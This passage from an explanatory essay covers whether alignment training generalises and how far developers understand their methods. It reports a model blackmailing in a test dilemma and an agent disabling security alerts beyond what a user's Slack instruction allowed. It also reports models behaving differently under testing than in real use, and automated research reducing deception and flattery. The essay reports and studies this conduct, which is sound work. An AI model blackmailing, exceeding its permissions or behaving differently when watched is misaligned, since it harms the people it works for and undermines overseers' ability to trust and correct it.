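| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The researchers were surprised that training a model on examples of an AI declining to do wrong, in situations much like the test, barely changed its behaviour. The advice examples were much less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only advised. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment.

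Training a model on situations like the test helped less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. Its test score was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in general.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work. For example, they can't fully explain why a model learns more about the values Anthropic wants it to have from documents than from chats with the same content. They say these gaps limit how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

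The effect of alignment training can also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Someone who examined only the last stage of training would not have predicted the difference.

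By December 2026, Lindsey had concluded that alignment training often generalises poorly. He wrote that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose best methods did generalise. Developers can find training that generalises, but they usually have to test it to know whether it does.

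OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, and that how well their measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. In one study, OpenAI looked at models that often reason about the tests they are taking. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although someone who knew about Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have expected them to behave worse outside the test. So developers can't safely assume they know whether tests make a model's behavior look better or worse than it is in real use.

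Models also behave unexpectedly in real use. After a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The mistake is easy to explain afterwards but would have been hard to anticipate.

### Whether improving a model takes understanding

Developers keep improving their models despite these gaps. Like everyday use, this improvement is evidence of understanding only if it would be much less likely without understanding.

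Training can improve a model greatly without anyone knowing what the changes to its weights mean, because an algorithm makes those changes automatically. Developers can also improve the training without knowing why one recipe works better than another, by trying several and keeping the one that scores best.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in AI models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults in the study. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

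Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help, though it should have if improvement depended mainly on experts' understanding.

But the agents had read the literature, so they had access to much of what human researchers had learned. The study also covered only faults that existing tests can measure. Without a good test, trial and error can't show whether a change worked, and understanding may matter more.

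Developers also test explanations of a model's behavior, rather than working only by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail and ran experiments to choose between them. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in a dramatic situation where it could act for itself, the model fell back on what it had learned before that training, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI. This explanation fits the finding that the model behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. It also suggested training the model on stories about AIs that behave well, and this remedy worked.

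That is real explanatory understanding, although it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its inner parts. Other improvements came with much less understanding. In one experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to the training conversations and varied the instructions more. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the test dilemmas improved faster than it did without these changes, which surprised the researchers.

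Correctly predicting the result of something nobody has tried yet, especially what a change will make worse, is a better sign of understanding than improving a model. The researchers who changed 1995 to 1998 could make such a prediction about a single sum. If next year's chatbot answers more of the plumber's tax questions correctly, its developers will have found something that works, but they may still be unable to tell him which questions it used to get right and will now get wrong.
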